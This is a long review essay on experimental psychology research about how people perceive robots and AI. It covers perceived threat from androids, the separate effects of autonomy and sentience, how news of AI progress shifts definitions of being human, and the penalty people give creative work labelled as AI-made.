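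Both kinds of threat mediated these attitudes, but realistic threat was often the stronger mediator. We would expect this if people were mainly reasoning about safety, since a robot that can ignore an order to stop is harder to control. The rise in identity threat is more interesting because disobedience doesn't obviously make humans less unique. The rise may reflect a real concern about human distinctiveness, or people who had become worried about robots may have agreed with any negative statement about them.

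The other experiment is harder to explain as reasoning about safety. In *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016) analysed data from 311 people in the United States. Each watched a four-minute documentary-style video that included an interview with either Geminoid HI-2, an android built to look like its engineer, or NAO, a humanoid robot that is clearly a machine. In half the videos, the robot and a narrator claimed that these new robots outperform humans at tasks such as weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving. In the other half, they said only that the robots could do these things.

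| Average rating | Android, outperforms humans | Android, no comparison | Humanoid, outperforms humans | Humanoid, no comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic threat (1 to 7) | 4.88 | 4.33 | 4.25 | 4.49 |
| Identity threat (1 to 7) | 4.56 | 3.87 | 3.65 | 3.74 |
| Support for robotics research (1 to 10) | 5.12 | 5.94 | 5.85 | 5.21 |

The claim of superiority raised both kinds of threat only when an android, rather than a humanoid, made it. People who heard the claim found the android more threatening than the humanoid, by about 0.5 standard deviations on realistic threat and 0.6 on identity threat. Superior ability had no reliable effect by itself, which surprised the researchers.

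The claim that robots outdo humans raised realistic threat for the android but not for the humanoid. Fear of losing jobs can't explain this difference alone, because it should have applied to both robots. The android didn't seem more capable either, since 85 people who watched the interviews in a pilot study rated the two robots as about equally able to do the physical and mental tasks. The distinctiveness account predicts this pattern quite well, because a robot that both looks human and outdoes humans leaves people fewer ways to tell themselves apart from it.

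A threat to human distinctiveness isn't the only possible explanation for the result. An android that outdoes people could take jobs for which employers want a human face, and Yogeeswaran and colleagues point out that in a conflict it would be hard to distinguish from a person. Films about murderous androids might also have influenced people's reactions. The experiment used only one robot of each type, and the researchers acknowledge that the two may have differed in other ways, such as how friendly or repellent they seemed.

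Without the claim of superiority, people found the android no more threatening than the humanoid, unlike in the photograph studies. One possible reason is that the two robots differed less in human likeness. People in the pilot rated Geminoid, the android, 5.10 out of 7 and NAO, the humanoid, 4.05, a much smaller gap than between the photographed androids and humanoids. The threat questions were also about robots in general, not the one in the video.

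### Describing autonomy and sentience separately

None of these experiments fully separates feeling from acting. Someone who reads that a machine has emotions may assume that it also has wishes and will act on them. Pauketat and colleagues designed their research to deal with this problem. They define autonomy as the capacity to self-govern and sentience as the capacity to sense and feel. Autonomy is close to agency but requires more. For example, a chess program shows some agency when it plans its moves, but it isn't autonomous because it doesn't choose to play chess.

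Researchers first ran three pilot studies with 374 US adults to find out what ordinary people mean by "autonomy" and "sentience". One group of 124 defined both words, another 100 ranked capacities associated with them, and 150 tested draft descriptions. People associated autonomy with a fairly tight set of capacities, such as independence, self-control and making one's own choices. Their idea of sentience was looser, centring on feelings such as pain and pleasure but also including self-awareness, humanlike intelligence, life and free will. So if a company announced a sentient machine, many people would probably assume it could also make its own decisions.

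The researchers preregistered the four main experiments, which had 2,702 participants in total, all US adults. Each participant read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems and looks up information. In a short example, a breeze cooled the room. The autonomous Corion turned itself on, abandoned its calculations and read about wind and heat instead, while the version without autonomy stayed off until someone turned it on. The sentient Corion felt "intense pleasure" at the breeze, and the version without sentience felt nothing.

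In every version, participants then read about Corion's working day, in which the boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime after its colleagues had stopped. They rated Corion's mind and then answered questions about AI in general. Three of these questions, including "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people", measured perceived harm. Others measured moral concern (for example, whether robots and AIs deserve respect) and support for banning advanced AI.

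Experiment 1 (254 participants) varied only autonomy, and Experiment 2 (256 participants) varied only sentience. Experiment 3 (741 participants) combined the descriptions to create four versions of Corion: autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Experiment 4 (1,451 participants) repeated this without the words "autonomy" and "sentience", in case the labels had clashed with people's existing ideas.

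The table gives effects in standard deviations, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. Pauketat and colleagues report Experiments 3 and 4 with a different statistic, called F, which can be converted approximately:

effect in standard deviations ≈ 2 × √(F ÷ residual degrees of freedom).

For example, autonomy's effect on perceived harm in Experiment 4 is 2 × √(4.10 ÷ 1,447), or about 0.11.

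| Effect of describing Corion as… | Mind perception | Moral concern (treatment of AI) | Perceived harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous (Experiment 1) | 1.47 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Sentient (Experiment 2) | 2.14 | 0.24, not reliable | 0.32 |
| Autonomous (Experiment 3) | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Sentient (Experiment 3) | 2.49 | 0.41 | not reliable |
| Autonomous (Experiment 4) | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Sentient (Experiment 4) | 1.97 | 0.28 | not reliable |

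Sentience clearly did more than autonomy to make people see a mind in Corion. The researchers also conclude that it raised moral concern more, but the results vary by experiment. The difference is clearest in Experiment 3 and nearly disappears in Experiment 4, while the separate experiments suggest the opposite. In Experiment 4, either capacity alone raised moral concern, and having both didn't reliably raise it further. The story about overtime may have added to these effects, since mistreatment matters more if the victim can suffer.

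Autonomy raised perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it, but the effects were small. The largest experiment, Experiment 4, found the smallest effect, 0.11 standard deviations. If answers roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who had read about an autonomous Corion would expect more harm from AI than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 53% of the time. In Experiment 1 the figure would be about 58%. Autonomy explained about 1% of the variation in perceived harm in Experiment 3 and 0.3% in Experiment 4.

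Sentience raised perceived harm only in Experiment 2, where the description of Corion didn't mention autonomy. Participants there seem to have assumed that a sentient Corion would be more autonomous, because they rated it about 37 points higher out of 100 on autonomy than the other version. In Experiments 3 and 4, participants read whether Corion could act on its own, and sentience no longer had a reliable effect on perceived harm. The simplest reading is that people expect harm from a feeling machine mainly when they assume it will act on its feelings. Pauketat and colleagues suggest the same, and an exploratory analysis of Experiment 4 supports it. They also note that Experiment 3 took place after the release of ChatGPT, when news coverage of AI had changed, so the description of autonomy may not be the only reason for the difference.

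The overall finding that autonomy raises perceived threat more than sentience does should be treated with some caution. In Experiment 4, the effect of autonomy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043) and the effect of sentience was not significant (p = 0.230), but this doesn't show that the two effects differ. When the researchers compared the four versions of Corion directly, they found no reliable difference in perceived harm between any two of them, including the autonomy-only and sentience-only versions. Their meta-analysis doesn't resolve the question either. It found larger average effects for sentience (0.90 against 0.70), but it averaged over all the outcomes, most of which don't measure threat.

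Support for bans didn't rise and fall with perceived harm. Autonomy had no reliable effect on support in any experiment. Sentience increased it in Experiment 2, reduced it in Experiment 3 and had no effect in Experiment 4, which looks more like noise than a stable response. Reading about one imaginary assistant probably isn't enough to change people's views on policy.

### Whether eeriness and danger are different outcomes

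Gray and Wegner found that machines said to feel unnerve people, while machines said to act on their own hardly do. But Pauketat and colleagues found that acting on its own, if anything, makes AI seem harmful. These findings can't be reconciled by supposing that people expect feeling machines to act, because people rated the feeling Delta-Cray no higher on agency than the ordinary computer (both averaged 1.83) and still found it unsettling.

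A better explanation is that the researchers measured different things. Gray and Wegner asked people how they felt after reading about a particular machine, while Pauketat and colleagues asked what AI in general might do to people. People can easily find something very creepy without expecting it to hurt them, as with a ventriloquist's dummy, or the reverse, as with a badly maintained lorry.

Creepiness may also raise ratings of danger, though, as it could have done with the android photographs. Other differences between the experiments could also explain some of the conflict. The Delta-Cray felt hunger and fear, which give a creature reasons to take things or protect itself, while Corion mostly enjoyed a breeze. And the public had seen many more emotional chatbots by the time of the later experiments than in 2012.

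The direct way to test whether unease affects judgments of danger would be to describe machines as autonomous, sentient, both or neither, and ask people how uneasy the machines make them and how much harm they expect. If unease and expected harm are separate responses, sentience should mainly raise unease and autonomy should mainly raise expected harm. If unease affects judgments of danger, sentience should raise both, and the people it unsettles most should expect the most harm.

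The distinctiveness account doesn't predict whether people should defend agency or experience, so it could explain either result. Agency seems more distinctively human when people are compared with animals, which plainly feel pain and hunger, but experience seems more distinctive when they are compared with machines, which already play chess and drive cars. Gray and Wegner favour experience as the core of what people think humans are. Pauketat and colleagues cite research suggesting that people feel more threatened over capacities they consider uniquely human, such as autonomy, than over those they share with animals, such as pain.

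People who read about a sentient Corion were, if anything, more willing to grant moral consideration to AI. This result is harder to explain as a reaction to threat, because people whose sense of being special was threatened might be expected to insist that machines deserve nothing. They may have felt both threatened and sympathetic, but the average response wasn't defensive.

### When fear of autonomy is a bias

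Suspicion of feeling machines and suspicion of autonomous ones need different treatment, because autonomy is directly relevant to risk. A rough way to think about the harm to expect from a machine is

expected harm = chance it does something harmful × chance nobody stops it × damage if nobody does.

A machine that sets its own goals may do something its owners never considered, which raises the chance of harm. If it can also ignore commands or turn itself back on, people are less likely to be able to stop it. Złotowski and colleagues' robots could disregard orders, and Corion left its assigned work to read about the wind. These facts are evidence of risk, so someone who learns them should become more worried.

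In all of these experiments, the description of autonomy was itself evidence of danger, so they don't show a bias in the sense of a judgment that changes with the threat while the evidence stays the same. Although Corion is fictional and the harm questions were about AI in general, participants read about Corion as a new assistant. If they believed the description, they had learned something about what real AI can now do, and raising their estimate of harm by half a point on a seven-point scale, as in Experiment 1, was hardly an overreaction.

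Fear of autonomy could still be biased if it went beyond what the evidence supports. For instance, researchers could describe two systems with the same permissions, safeguards and record of ignoring instructions, but say that one "decides what it wants to do" and the other "selects the next task automatically". If people expected more harm from the first, the wording would account for the difference. To show that the sense of human distinctiveness was the cause, researchers would also need to manipulate it. The study by Yogeeswaran and colleagues came closer to a matched comparison than the others, because its android and humanoid made identical claims about what they could do.

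People can also fear autonomy too little. In Gray and Wegner's experiment, a computer said to plan and act independently unnerved people only slightly more than an ordinary one. Anyone who judged danger by their unease would have worried more about the computer said to feel than about the one said to act on its own.

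## News of AI progress and the definition of being human

The experiments so far asked people to judge machines. People can also preserve the distinction between humans and machines by changing which human traits they think matter. Once machines are better at logic, someone who used to say that logic makes us human can say that love does instead. This would be an example of social creativity.

At Stanford, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin began studying how news of AI progress affects people's definition of being human after the program AlphaGo beat the world's top players at the board game Go. As Simmons (2023) recounts in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, they noticed that people discussing such news often sounded defensive and brought up what AI couldn't yet do. Their paper, *The AI Effect* (2023), reports five studies with 5,111 people in total.

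### Shared and distinctive traits

Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes and divided them into two sets of ten:

- *Shared with AI*: language, logic, communication, memory, computation, following rules, predicting the future, and the ability to recognise faces, detect sounds and sense temperatures.
- *Distinctive to humans*: culture, beliefs, desires, morality, spirituality, humour, happiness, love, personality and relationships.

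To check this division, Santoro and Monin asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each attribute. Respondents rated humans as more capable on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones. The division therefore reflects what people believed about AI at the time. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Santoro and Monin note that participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known. People who now joke with a chatbot every day might class humour as a shared attribute.

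In the main experiment, about 400 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and about 400 read one on the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential various attributes are to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to distinctively human attributes, such as personality, morality and relationships. Santoro and Monin called this the AI effect. They had also expected lower ratings for attributes that humans share with AI, but those ratings didn't fall.

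The rise may have been only a small change in how people think about humanity, even if it was statistically reliable. An experiment with 400 people per group has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

Santoro and Monin then tested two other explanations for the effect. Articles about AI often describe a nonhuman thing in human terms, which might make readers dwell on human traits whether or not the thing is AI. Participants might also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. The effect persisted in tests of both explanations. In the final study, simply mentioning that AI was advancing was enough to produce it. Most people already knew this, so they can't have learned much from the reminder.

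The reminder could still have changed their answers without threatening anyone. Suppose you ask people what is essential to a bicycle after they have read about either motorbikes or trees. Those who read about motorbikes will probably put more weight on pedals because motorbikes don't have them, even though they feel no threat. Similarly, someone who has just thought about AI may take "essential to being human" to mean "what sets humans apart from AI". Monin himself points out that when people compared humans with animals, they cited language, reason and logic as defining traits.

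### Compensating for a defeat at Go

Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*, first found that AI's defeat of a human Go champion threatened rationality and refinement, two qualities people associate with humanity. They predicted that people would compensate by valuing other qualities, such as emotional responsiveness.

In three studies, researchers prompted some participants to compare humans with machines. Compared with a control group, these participants tended to rate the alternative qualities as uniquely human in the first study, and to rate humans as superior to machines on those qualities in the second and third. In a fourth study, a perceived loss of distinctiveness on the threatened qualities led people to consider the alternative ones valuable to being human. This fourth study comes closer than the AI effect to showing compensation,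 because it links the new values to a perceived loss and not just to thoughts of AI.

Calling emotional responsiveness uniquely human, unlike calling it valuable, implies that machines don't have it. A machine's win at Go isn't evidence about whether machines respond emotionally, so if it makes people surer that they don't, that would look like bias. But the comparison may simply have reminded people of a difference they already believed in.

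### Three experiments on robotic agency

*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (2025) is the most direct attempt to manipulate the threat, and reports three experiments with 920 Chinese participants. The researchers predicted that people who think robots have a lot of agency will treat agency as less important to being human.

The first experiment had 240 participants in three equal groups. One group read that robots such as ChatGPT and Ernie Bot, a Chinese chatbot, had reached a remarkable level of agency. Another read that robots were still in their infancy, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the four-legged robot Spot as examples. The third group read nothing. Everyone then rated how much robots have seven agency capacities, including planning, communication and thought, and whether these capacities are more essential for robots (1) or for humans (7).

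| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Read about capable robots | Read nothing | Read about limited robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency of robots | 5.18 | 4.41 | 3.06 |
| Agency more essential for humans than for robots | 4.65 | 5.01 | 5.20 |

People who had read about capable robots rated agency as less essential for humans than people who had read about limited robots did, by 0.59 standard deviations. Their average was still above 4, the middle of the scale, so they leaned towards considering agency more essential for humans.

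The second experiment had 350 participants and dropped the group that read nothing. It added measures of distinctiveness threat, using statements adapted from Ferrari and colleagues' android research, and of the importance of experience, including desires, emotions and personality. Reading about capable robots raised the sense of threat by 0.84 standard deviations (5.10 against 4.09) and lowered the importance of agency by about 0.48, but had no reliable effect on the importance of experience.

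In a mediation analysis, threat accounted for about a fifth of the total effect on agency (indirect effect −0.082, confidence interval −0.179 to −0.008). The interval barely excludes zero, and mediation results can't establish that the threat caused the ratings to fall.

The third experiment was meant to establish this by manipulating threat. All 330 participants first read about advances in robotic agency. Half then read that robots' behaviour is enough to show that they have agency similar to humans'. The other half read that it isn't, because the mechanisms behind the behaviour are fundamentally different. The first group reported much more distinctiveness threat (5.66 against 4.02, a difference of 1.39 standard deviations) and rated agency as slightly less essential for humans (p = 0.034). Ratings of experience again didn't differ reliably.

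The partial eta squared for agency was 0.014, meaning that the manipulation explained about 1.4% of the variation that remained after accounting for other factors in the analysis. This is a difference of about 0.24 standard deviations. If the whole difference came from threat, it would allow a rough estimate of how much threat contributed in the second experiment, where the sense of threat rose by less:

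effect through threat ≈ 0.24 × (0.84 ÷ 1.39) ≈ 0.14 standard deviations.

The total effect on how people rated agency there was about 0.48, so even on a generous reading, threat would account for only a little under a third of it.

### What a lower score means

The generous reading is hard to defend because the third experiment varied more than the threat. One group was told that robots have humanlike agency and the other that they don't. This information bears directly on whether agency sets humans apart, so anyone who believed it should have changed their answer, however secure they felt about being human.

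The scale makes this problem worse. People rate whether planning is "more essential for humans versus robots", so their answers can change just because their view of robots has changed. For example, someone might always consider planning vital to being human. With a Roomba in mind, they might choose 6, because a vacuum cleaner hardly needs to plan. With ChatGPT in mind, they might choose 5, because planning now seems essential to the robot too. The researchers would record a fall in the importance of agency to humanity, although this person's idea of humanity had not changed.

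The ratings of experience fit this explanation quite well. The texts said robots could think and act but didn't say they could feel, so readers had no reason to change their answers about feelings. But people defending human distinctiveness might be expected to shift their emphasis to feelings, as they apparently did in Cha and colleagues' studies.

One result does favour the threat account. If people were only reporting what robots can do, their importance ratings should follow perceived agency fairly closely. But in the first experiment, compared with reading nothing, reading about limited robots lowered perceived agency by 1.35 points and raised the importance rating by only 0.19, not a reliable change. Reading about capable robots raised perceived agency by just 0.77 points, yet lowered the importance rating by 0.36. The researchers conclude that people redefine humanity only when someone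 emphasises how capable robots are. But with 80 people per group, this uneven pattern could easily be due to chance.

Researchers could settle much of this by asking separately how essential planning is to being human and how essential it is to being a robot. The rating for humans should fall if people are redefining humanity. If they are only reporting progress in robotics, that rating should stay the same and the rating for robots should rise.

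### Promoting some traits or demoting others

The two main sets of experiments produced conflicting results. Santoro and Monin found that when AI advances, people rate the traits it lacks as more essential to being human. In the experiments on robotic agency, people instead rated the traits AI has as less essential.

| | Santoro and Monin | *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* |
|---|---|---|
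| Comparison | AI progress against trees or no article | Capable robots against limited robots |
| Question | How essential is the trait to being human? | Is the trait more essential for humans or for robots? |
| Traits that AI has | No fall | Lower |
| Traits that AI lacks | Higher | No reliable change |

The researchers behind the second set offer two reasons for the difference. First, the shared traits that Santoro and Monin tested included computation and detecting sounds, which people have long associated with machines. If people already considered these traits unimportant to being human, the ratings had little room to fall. Second, everyone in the second experiment on robotic agency read about a robot, even if only a Roomba. Thinking about any robot may make feelings seem especially human, so both groups may already have rated experience highly.

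Both explanations are plausible, but the first doesn't cover every trait. Language and logic were also on Santoro and Monin's shared list, and philosophers have treated them as marks of humanity for centuries. Santoro reports that people didn't consider logic less central to human nature even though humans are no longer the best at it.

A simpler explanation is that the questions were worded differently. Santoro and Monin asked only about humans, so people could acknowledge progress in AI without lowering any rating, which is nearly impossible on the other scale. Until someone repeats the experiments on robotic agency with a question about humans alone, the evidence for promotion is better than the evidence for demotion.

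Social identity theory doesn't help to choose between them, because valuing something new and devaluing something lost both count as social creativity. The theory would be contradicted only if people did neither, or if they became less inclined to see humans as special.

### When machines make humans seem less special

In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate their own agency and experience, and how uniquely human each is, before and after seeing a language model's responses. Afterwards, people rated their own agency and experience more highly but considered both less uniquely human.

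The second change is the opposite of what Cha and colleagues found for emotional responsiveness. This may be because people in the later study saw what a machine could write, rather than only comparing humans with machines. It is harder to insist that only humans can communicate while reading a good reply from a chatbot. People might have rated their own minds higher as a defence, while giving up the belief that only humans have such abilities. The higher ratings might also come from answering the same questions twice, which a before-and-after comparison alone can't rule out.

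A survey suggests that teenagers who use AI more also see humans as less distinct from it. Pan, Xu and Ward (2025), in *Exploring Associations Among AI Usage, Anthropomorphism, and Perceived Human Uniqueness in Adolescents*, asked 487 people aged 13 to 19 to rate humans and AI from 0 to 10 on agency and experience, then subtracted the AI rating from the human one to measure perceived human uniqueness. On average, participants rated humans about 3.8 points higher on agency and 6.0 higher on experience. For each extra point on a five-point scale of AI use, the gap was about 0.6 points smaller on agency and 0.8 smaller on experience.

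Heavier users gave AI higher ratings but didn't rate humans reliably lower. Using AI may make it seem more like a mind, or teenagers who already see it that way may use it more. Either way, frequent users don't seem to compensate by distinguishing humans more sharply from AI.

Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that AI can also change how people see one another for the worse. They argue that a machine with apparent emotions seems close enough to a human to affect judgments of humans in general. Because people still think the machine has less of a mind than a person, the association pulls their idea of a person down towards the machine, an effect Kim and McGill call assimilation.

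In one experiment, 280 people read an article about AI that ended in one of two ways. One ending described AI as able to understand emotions and respond with empathy, while the other stressed that it couldn't really feel. Participants then rated AI and an ordinary person, such as a stranger on the street, on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a fully developed human).

| Average position, 0 to 100 | Emotionally capable AI | Emotionally limited AI |
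|---|---|---|
| AI | 40.89 | 26.63 |
| Ordinary person | 77.76 | 83.43 |
| Gap | 36.87 | 56.80 |

The gap was about 20 points smaller after the article on emotionally capable AI. About 14 of those points came from higher ratings of AI and 6 from lower ratings of people. All participants also read about harsh working conditions in Amazon's warehouses, then chose whether they would like an Amazon or a Costco gift card if they won a draw. About 65% of those who had read about emotionally capable AI chose Amazon, compared with 52% of the others. Kim and McGill take this as a sign that the first group cared less about the workers.

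The article on limited AI may have caused some of the difference by raising people's opinion of humans, since it praised the "intrinsic human empathy and intuition" that machines lack. Another experiment, with 651 participants, partly addresses this problem by including a more neutral comparison. People who read about an AI therapist that responds to subtle emotions dehumanised others slightly more than people who read about a program that analyses surveys (3.12 against 2.86 on a seven-point scale). Reading about an AI that makes complex medical diagnoses had no reliable effect (2.92).

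Kim and McGill also considered whether people demean others because they feel threatened. In an experiment, 451 people watched a robot called Atlas either dance or do parkour. Pilot participants had seen more mind in the dancing robot. When an accompanying text described Atlas's abilities as moderate, people who saw it dance dehumanised others more than those who saw it do parkour (3.32 against 2.99). When the text added that Atlas could see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays, the dance group dehumanised others less (2.83 against 3.16). This reversal remained after adjusting for how threatened people felt by the robot and how advanced they thought it was.

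This result fits poorly with the distinctiveness account. A dancing robot with ordinary abilities blurs the boundary between humans and machines more than one with X-ray vision, so people should have been most eager to defend humanity after seeing the ordinary robot. Instead, they had the lowest opinion of other people after seeing it.

The findings don't flatly contradict the AI effect, since people can consider love more essential to being human while doubting that a stranger has much of it. The machines also differed between the studies. Santoro and Monin's participants could still define humans by their feelings because they thought AI had none, but Kim and McGill's participants met machines that seemed to have feelings, or at least to respond to them. The researchers who ran the robotic agency experiments worry that people will become hostile if robots come to copy humans fully and leave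 them no distinctive traits. Kim and McGill's evidence suggests that people might also think less of humans.

### From a new definition to a claim about AI

People can redefine what it means to be human without making an error. Whether love matters more than logic is largely a question of values, so no fact about a machine makes either answer false. People can also have good reasons to reconsider, because if a machine with no inner life could do logic perfectly well, that would be a reason to doubt that logic was ever what made human lives valuable.

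Redefining intelligence in response to AI progress becomes an error when someone uses the new definition as evidence about what AI can do. Someone might accept that a program writes working software, decide that real intelligence requires feelings, and conclude that the program isn't really intelligent. So far this is only a choice of words. But if they then conclude that the program couldn't plan a cyberattack, they are predicting its abilities from a definition they adopted for other reasons. A program without feelings may still be able to plan one.

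The definition is even less informative if people chose it because machines didn't meet it. Suppose AI has 10 of Santoro and Monin's 20 traits and people treat the other 10 as essential. AI then acquires five of those, and people narrow the essential traits to the remaining five. An observer who counted only essential traits would find that AI had none both times and miss its increase from 10 traits to 15. The same problem can arise when researchers revise an intelligence test after a machine passes it, or when critics change their standards for art, although both groups may also have found real faults in the old standard.

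People can easily move from valuing an ability to predicting that AI won't acquire it. Monin told Simmons that many competencies "won't be taken over by AI" and that people will value them more and more. If the AI effect carries over from questionnaires to working life, it supports the claim about what people will value, but not the claim about what AI will take over, which depends on what engineers manage to build. Kim and McGill point out that AI therapists are already in use.

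It is less clear that ordinary people often make this mistake. If news of progress led them to deny AI other human qualities, they should rate a more intelligent AI as less moral, since morality was on Santoro and Monin's list of distinctively human traits. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, found the reverse. In one pilot study, 331 people in the UK read either that experts expected AI to surpass human intelligence or that they expected it never to match it. Those who read the first forecast expected AI to be more moral (3.20 against 2.57 on a seven-point scale), though still less moral than the average human. They also expected it to be more dangerous (5.08 against 4.05).

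The participants seem to have inferred one good quality from another. Myers and Everett contrast this inference with the orthogonality thesis, a philosophical claim that an artificial agent can become more intelligent without becoming more moral. Relying on the inference would be a mistake, but a different one from defending human distinctiveness. The participants' higher ratings of danger suggest that they didn't dismiss AI to protect their sense of being special.

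How essential people consider a trait to being human can therefore change independently of how much they attribute it to AI. A person might come to see morality as more central to being human and also attribute more of it to machines. To test whether redefining humanity distorts judgments of AI, researchers would need to measure both in the same people and add questions about AI capability that can be scored for accuracy. They could remind half the participants of AI's progress, ask all of them what is essential to being human, and then have them predict which problems a particular model will solve. If redefinition leads to error, the people who changed their definition most should also underestimate the model most.

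## The same work labelled as human or AI

Imagine that a gallery shows two visitors the same painting, telling one that a person painted it and the other that an AI did. If the second visitor finds it less creative, the brushwork can't be the reason, because both of them saw the same brushwork. Researchers do this with large groups, assign the labels at random and compare the averages:

label effect = average rating with the AI label − average rating with the human label.

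This design avoids the main weakness of the android photographs, where changing the robot also changed the evidence about what robots can do. Here the evidence of the maker's ability is the work itself, which stays the same. People who call a painting creative usually mean to credit its maker, so if they rate the same painting as less creative when it is labelled as AI-made, they aren't judging the machine's ability by its output alone.

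People may have good reasons to rate a picture lower when it is labelled as AI-made than when it is labelled as human-made. The label gives them information they can't see in the picture, such as whether anybody meant anything by it. Changing the label also doesn't necessarily change how threatened people feel, so a label effect is evidence of a motive only if researchers can connect it to threat. And the human label may raise ratings instead of the AI label lowering them.

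In *Will people embrace AI art?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people recruited on a Chinese campus to rate 80 paintings from 1 to 9. AI had made all of them, but half were labelled "Created by AI" and half carried an invented artist's name. People rated the supposedly human paintings higher for creativity, beauty, delicacy and liking, by 0.63 to 0.92 standard deviations. Each painting kept the same label throughout, so the two halves could have differed in quality. The researchers checked this by collecting ratings from people who saw no labels, and found no reliable difference between the halves.

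### Creativity, awe and human uniqueness

*Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) argues that the label effect protects people's belief in human uniqueness. In four experiments with 1,708 people, participants liked the same artwork less when they thought AI had made it. A mediation analysis links this to participants seeing the AI-labelled work as less creative and then feeling less awe. Du, one of the researchers, told UBC News (*People dislike AI art because it threatens their humanity*, 2023) that people preferred whichever work had the human label, whether or not a human had made it.

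Only the labels were randomly assigned, so it is less certain that judgments of creativity affected awe. Someone who felt unmoved by a painting labelled as AI-made might have then concluded that it wasn't very creative.

The main evidence for a motive is that the effect was stronger among people who believe that creativity is uniquely human. Millet and colleagues suggest that these people play down AI art to protect a worldview that it threatens. But anyone who sincerely holds this belief should rate an AI painting as less creative to be consistent, even if they don't feel threatened by it. Similarly, someone who thinks that only wine from Champagne can be champagne won't use the name for an English sparkling wine.

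The loss of awe is harder to explain by consistency alone, since people can feel awe at a sunset, which nobody made. But they may admire a painting partly as an achievement and believe that a machine achieves less. Millet and colleagues inferred threat from which people showed the effect most. They didn't measure it, despite the headline of the UBC article.

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, found that AI models, like people, favoured text labelled as human. Their experiments used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial incident in many styles. A language model has no human identity to defend, so the same pattern of ratings can arise without that motive. But the models may have picked up the preference from what people write, in which case the result does little to explain why people have it.

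### Sixteen experiments on creative writing

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026, *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*) reports by far the largest set of label experiments, which is about fiction and poetry. The 16 preregistered experiments had 27,491 participants, recruited between March 2023 and June 2024. In most of the experiments, everyone read text that ChatGPT had written, but some believed that a poet or an earlier participant had written it.

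Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* reports that readers rated creative writing 6.2% lower on average when they believed AI was involved. A story that would score 5 out of 7 with a human label would score about 4.7 with an AI label. The penalty is small, but the researchers tried many ways of changing it and found none that worked reliably.

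| What the researchers varied | Change in the penalty |
|---|---|
| First-person or third-person writing | Not consistent |
| Poetry or prose | None reliable |
| Human, animal, alien or robot characters | Not consistent |
| Judging artistry or objective quality | None reliable |
| Reading first about AI's emotional or cognitive abilities | None reliable |
| Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture | Larger in one experiment, unchanged in two repeats |
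| A person using AI, instead of AI alone | None reliable |

Poor writing by ChatGPT can't explain the penalty, since readers in both groups saw the same text, but it could have increased the penalty by making readers more suspicious of AI. To address this, Raj and colleagues used five short stories in the last experiment that had won a writing competition between 2018 and 2022. Among 1,572 people, the stories scored 0.393 points lower on a scale of appeal when readers thought AI had written them, and 0.390 points lower when they thought a person had written them using AI.

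The second figure is some evidence against the idea that people are defending human authors, because they might then be expected to give a human who used AI at least some credit. They could instead be punishing the human for letting a machine do work they see as human, much as groups punish impostors. But the evidence varies by medium. In experiments on visual art, Horton and colleagues found that people valued joint work by humans and AI more than work by AI alone, though less than work by humans alone.

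The penalty also didn't appear on every measure. In the experiment comparing poetry with prose, with 2,755 participants, the label had no reliable effect on ratings of creativity or quality, though people enjoyed the pieces less when they were labelled as AI-written. In another experiment, participants could give up a 10-cent bonus to read a second piece, and the label made no reliable difference to whether they did. Ten cents is a weak test of how much people value literature, but the result is a reason not to assume that people who rate AI writing lower will also avoid it.

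In two of their experiments, with about 900 people each, Raj and colleagues tested the threat explanation by measuring both how authentic the writing seemed and how much AI threatened people's identity. Authenticity mediated the penalty in both experiments, but identity threat did not mediate it in either. This is better evidence against the distinctiveness account than Millet and colleagues' results are for it, because Raj and colleagues measured threat.

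This evidence isn't conclusive, because people may carry a general unease about AI that one more short story doesn't increase. Authenticity doesn't explain much either. Someone who believes a program wrote a first-person poem about regret already has grounds for calling it inauthentic, so their rating may mostly be the label in different words.

### Four explanations and how to separate them

People might rate work lower when it is labelled as AI because they are defending human distinctiveness, because they expect AI work to be poor, because they value effort and authorship, or because they think it is wrong to make art this way. All four explanations predict lower ratings under the AI label, so researchers can't tell them apart without changing something besides the label. Hiding the maker's name doesn't help, because it removes the label effect whatever its cause.

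| Explanation | What to change | The penalty should shrink if people… |
|---|---|---|
| Defence of human distinctiveness | The sense of threat | feel secure about what makes humans special |
| Expected low quality | Beliefs about AI's ability | learn that AI is good at the task |
| Value of effort and authorship | Beliefs about how the work came about | think more effort or intention went into it |
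| Moral objection | Beliefs about how the system was built | think its makers treated artists fairly |

Raj and colleagues came close to running the second of these tests. Before judging a story, some of their participants read an article about AI's impressive emotional or cognitive abilities. This should have reduced the penalty if people mark down AI writing because they expect it to be bad, and increased it if they do so because capable machines threaten them. The penalty didn't reliably change. With 1,526 people in eight groups, the experiment could have missed a modest change, and the two effects could also have cancelled each other out.

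*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) offers different evidence against low expectations as the explanation. People devalued art with an AI label even when they reported that it was indistinguishable from human art. They can hardly have thought that the AI's work looked worse, but they could still have expected, for example, that less thought or feeling had gone into it.

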